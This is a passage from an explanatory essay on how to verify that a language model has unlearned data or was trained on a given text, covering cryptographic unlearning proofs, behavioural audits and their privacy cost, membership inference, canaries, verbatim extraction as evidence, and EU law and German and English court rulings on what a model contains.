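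"Closer to the retrained model" is a lower standard than "indistinguishable from it", and probably a fairer one. But it wouldn't be enough for knowledge that is dangerous in small amounts, because a model could be closer to the retrained one overall and still encode one lethal recipe. The test also needs both comparison models, and a developer who has already retrained a large language model from scratch could release that model instead.

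### Proving that the procedure ran

If only the procedure can be checked, as Thudi and colleagues argue, the developer could try to prove cryptographically that it ran. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a system for this. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that practically commit the company to one version of a file without revealing it, and SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computer carried out a particular calculation correctly. The company has to do the following:

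1. Publish hashes of its dataset and model.
2. Prove that training on that dataset produced that model.
3. When someone asks for deletion, prove that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and give the person a proof that the record is no longer in the dataset.
4. Repeat the proofs at every later update, so that it can't quietly put the record back.

The proof of training matters because a company that lied about its original dataset could give a valid proof of deletion while the record remained in the model. Users see only hashes and proofs, so they don't need to learn about other people's data.

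The main obstacle is computation. These are times for linear regression on 100 examples with ten features each, except in the last row.

| What the company proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 100 examples | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Removing ten examples by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Removing ten by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
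| Removing ten by training in reverse | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Making and checking the proof that a record is absent from the dataset takes under a second, so almost all the time is spent proving the training and unlearning. That time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Eisenhofer and colleagues expect better proof systems to help, but a network with four hidden neurons is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. Trusted hardware, which runs the calculation in a protected part of a chip and signs the result, could replace the SNARKs, but users would have to trust the manufacturer.

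Even a fast version of the system would not prove that a model had lost the information. The system accepts any agreed procedure, and the quickest one in the table, training in reverse, is the gradient ascent that left usable knowledge behind in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A company could therefore give a valid proof that it had run a method that doesn't work. The proof also covers only one exact record. If a second user had submitted the same diagnosis, or a web page had paraphrased it, the company could truthfully prove that the first user's record was gone while the model still knew the diagnosis.

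### Auditing without the company's help

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, propose an audit that needs neither a retrained reference model nor any change to the original training. It is based on "proof of ignorance", the idea that an unlearned model should demonstrably lack the deleted information. They tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could pass. Methods that push the model away from good performance on the deleted data failed and made the model worse in general. Methods that use estimates of how much each weight depends on the data also failed, even those with a formal certificate.

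The last result supports the view that an auditor should test the model as well as read the paperwork. Ye and colleagues also report that their audit resists fake unlearning and works on language models. But their verdict on fine-tuning is the opposite of Ribero's. The two groups used different tests and implementations, so both may be right about what they measured, but a developer who could choose between the audits could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. The parties should therefore agree on the test before anyone runs it.

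They also found that some methods could unlearn the target data while it remained in the original dataset. An audit that passes such a model tests only what the model retains. It doesn't show that the company has deleted its own copy of the data, and the patient may care about both.

Outside audits can also harm people who never asked for anything. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider an owner who may carry out only part of the unlearning, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the data that remains. The auditor can only send queries and read the probabilities that come back. For convex models, a class that includes logistic regression and whose training has a single best solution, Tang and colleagues prove that with a large enough dataset

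$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha').$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the audit passes an owner who did only part of the work, and $\alpha'$ is the chance that it fails an honest one. $\beta$ is how much better than guessing the auditor can use the audit to tell whether a particular record is in the retained data. $\kappa$ is large if that record affects the model much as the deleted data does, and small otherwise.

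A query that reveals whether the deleted records still influence the model also reveals the influence of similar records that the owner kept. To avoid this, the auditor would already have to know those records.

Tang and colleagues found that $\kappa$ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed record when the deleted data was at most a tenth of the dataset. If both error rates are 5%, then $\beta$ is at least $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, which would let the auditor guess right 59% of the time instead of 50%. Most records had a $\kappa$ near zero, so the risk falls on a few people whose data resembles data that someone else asked to delete.

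The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the same tension appeared in experiments with small networks trained on shopping records and with image classifiers. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for a language model, but the result is still a reason to give detailed access to a few auditors bound by confidentiality rather than to everyone who doubts the developer. The result applies only to audits that query the model, so cryptographic proofs might avoid the problem if they became practical.

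*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of access. It tested eleven unlearning methods and found that none combined good forgetting, good general performance, privacy and auditability. It defines auditability as how clearly a comparison of the original and unlearned models separates the deleted samples from the retained ones. Its own method widens that separation for an auditor with internal access and hides it from ordinary users. This would help an auditor confirm that the developer had treated the right samples differently. But because the developer trains the model to produce the separation, the separation alone is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

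### Proving that a model trained on a text

A novelist who suspects a company of training a model on her book has a different problem, because she has to prove something about the past. People often propose membership inference for this. In the simplest version, she measures the model's loss on her text and, if it is unusually low, concludes that the text was in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't be convincing evidence against a large commercial model. To say that a loss is unusually low, the author needs to know what it would have been without her text. If $D_0$ is the company's training data without the text $x$, $T$ is the test result and $S$ is the range of results that lead to an accusation, the false positive rate is

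$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right].$$

The probability is over models $f$ trained on $D_0$. Calculating it would mean training many such models. The author doesn't know what is in $D_0$ or how the company trained its model, and even one training run would be far too expensive.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues object to each. One is to run the test on articles published after the model's training ended. These can't have been in the training data, but they mention new events and people, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but works only for texts from that short period. The company may also have last collected texts from that source long before the cutoff, in which case none of the texts were in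 the training data.

Comparison texts also can't establish the false positive rate for a particular text, which is how often a model trained without that text would still have a low loss on it. Suppose that half of all training runs without a novel would produce a model with a low loss on it, and that the loss on every comparison text is always high. The false positive rate estimated from the comparison texts would be zero, but the true rate for the novel would be 50%.

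A third approach compares the published text with versions that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still find "Harry Potter" much more likely than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would still include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about them. Publishing the books changed what other people wrote online, so the unreleased version is no longer a fair comparison.

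### Why a random number works better

The author can avoid these problems by preparing before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit identifier, which researchers call a canary, to each article, perhaps in hidden page code that only a web crawler would read. There are a billion possible identifiers, each equally likely to be chosen. Later, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all of them and ranks them from lowest to highest. It accuses the company only if the real identifier is among the first $k$.

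If the model never trained on the identifier, and nothing else in its training data depended on it, the random choice is independent of the model. Any fixed model can put at most $k$ of the candidates in the first $k$ places. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of candidates, it follows that

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the identifier ranks first, the false positive rate is at most $1/10^9$, or one in a billion. If it ranks anywhere in the first 1,000, the bound is one in a million, and even a rank of ten million would keep the rate to 1%. Nobody has to know how the company trained the model, because all the randomness in the calculation comes from the newspaper's choice.

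If testing a billion strings is impractical, the newspaper can draw 999 alternatives at random. If the real identifier has a lower loss than all of them, the bound is one in 1,000. The newspaper must also count all its attempts. If it ran this test for 1,000 articles and reported only the best result, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

The bound assumes that the identifier carried no information and didn't spread. If other websites copied the article along with its hidden code, a model could learn the identifier from them. A canary also can't help with texts already online, and a developer could remove hidden code before training. If the identifier ranks 400-millionth, the newspaper has learned very little, since a model can train on a number once without remembering it. Watermarks work on a similar principle but spread the random choice through the text by making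 its wording slightly favour a secret list of words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that watermarks are detectable even when only 5% of the training text has them.

All of this assumes that the author must prove the claim without the company's records. The company could answer the question by searching its training data. A court that ordered the search, or drew its own conclusions if the company refused, wouldn't need a false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues' objection also assumes a fairly high standard of proof. A low loss of uncertain significance might still support the claim alongside other evidence, such as a log of the company's crawler visiting the site.

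### Extracting long passages

A model that reproduces a long passage from a short prompt provides much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the same kind of ranking. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that the author tries, and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of texts that could plausibly follow them. If those texts were about equally likely beforehand, then

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

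If every token in a 50-token passage had just two equally plausible options, there would be $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible passages, and someone who tried 1,000 prompts would have roughly one chance in a trillion of getting the right one by luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can exactly measure the set of possible passages or the set of prompts. The prompt also must not give away the passage. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats a string when told to, its output is not evidence of what was in its training data.

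One reply is that an optimised prompt can itself encode the text, as the soft-token attack showed. This objection is strong if the prompt was found by a long search, but weak if it was "What are the lyrics to this song?" Another reply is that the model may have learned the passage from someone else's copy, which extraction can't rule out. A novelist who recovers a page of her book has shown that the page was probably in the training data, but it may have come from a pirate site or a long quotation in a review.

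A correct short fact is almost no evidence of which documents a model trained on. For example, a model asked when the World Health Organization was founded could produce "1948" by chance, since there are perhaps a hundred plausible years, or could have learned it from any of thousands of documents. A summary of a novel is also weak evidence that a model trained on the novel itself, because the model could generate one from the book's Wikipedia page.

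### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the burden of proof on the party with the records. Under Article 5(2), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must follow the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, and the article doesn't define erasure for a model's weights.

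In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board addressed part of this gap in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymize the model, it may conclude that the developer has breached Article 5(2) of the GDPR. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, but "insignificant" is a lower standard than Deeb and Roger's zero mutual information.

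Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, divides the burden of proof. It covers products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. This resembles the compromise suggested above for an outsider who claims that a model has hidden knowledge.

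The best-known court decision about what a model contains is GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them for users both counted as reproduction under copyright law. An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

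Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA didn't need membership inference. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court established memorisation by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the model's outputs, and ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* adds that simple requests for a song's words were enough to produce them. OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify where in the model the text was stored, but the court held it was enough that the model could generate recognisable lyrics from patterns learned in training.

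That is a sensible standard for this kind of claim, and it resembles the definition of "encoded" used here, which requires only that a suitable prompt that doesn't contain the answer makes the model produce the text. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. This is true of how the weights work, but it doesn't account for the long matching passages. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

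The same regional court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, GEMA gave Suno the title, style and lyrics of six songs but nothing about their melody, harmony or arrangement, and the court recognised the original music in the results. Only the compositions were in dispute, so the lyrics in the prompts didn't supply the disputed material, although they may have constrained the rhythm. Running the same prompts through a generator that had never trained on the songs would have been a useful control. Suno says its model holds only learned patterns, and Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports the company plans to appeal.

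An English court had reached a different conclusion in November 2025, in Getty Images v Stability AI. According to krone.at's *Juristische Niederlage für KI-Musikgenerator Suno*, it decided that the image model did not store its training data. The courts considered different models and evidence, but they also disagreed about what counts as a copy. Under the Munich approach, a model contains a copy of a work if a simple prompt can retrieve it, even if nobody can locate it in the weights.

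### Claims about knowledge that these rules don't cover

Most claims that a model knows something fall outside all of these rules. The GDPR protects only personal data, so it gives nobody the right to have the WHO's founding date or instructions for growing a virus removed from a model. Copyright protects the wording of a text but usually not the facts in it. A model may therefore infringe copyright by memorising a song, but may not infringe it by learning far more from a history book and explaining it in new words.

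The product liability directive covers compensation for injury, certain damage to property and the loss of personal files. A court could use it to make a developer disclose logs from a model that had given someone dangerous advice. If the developer refused, the court might presume that the model was defective. Legal presumptions settle who has to pay when the facts remain uncertain, so a scientist could not use this one as evidence of what was in the weights.

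None of these rules requires researchers to prove that steering revealed a belief, so reviewers and readers have to decide what evidence to demand. The prompts, vectors and unsteered answers are easy to publish, and without them nobody else can check whether the vector supplied the answer.
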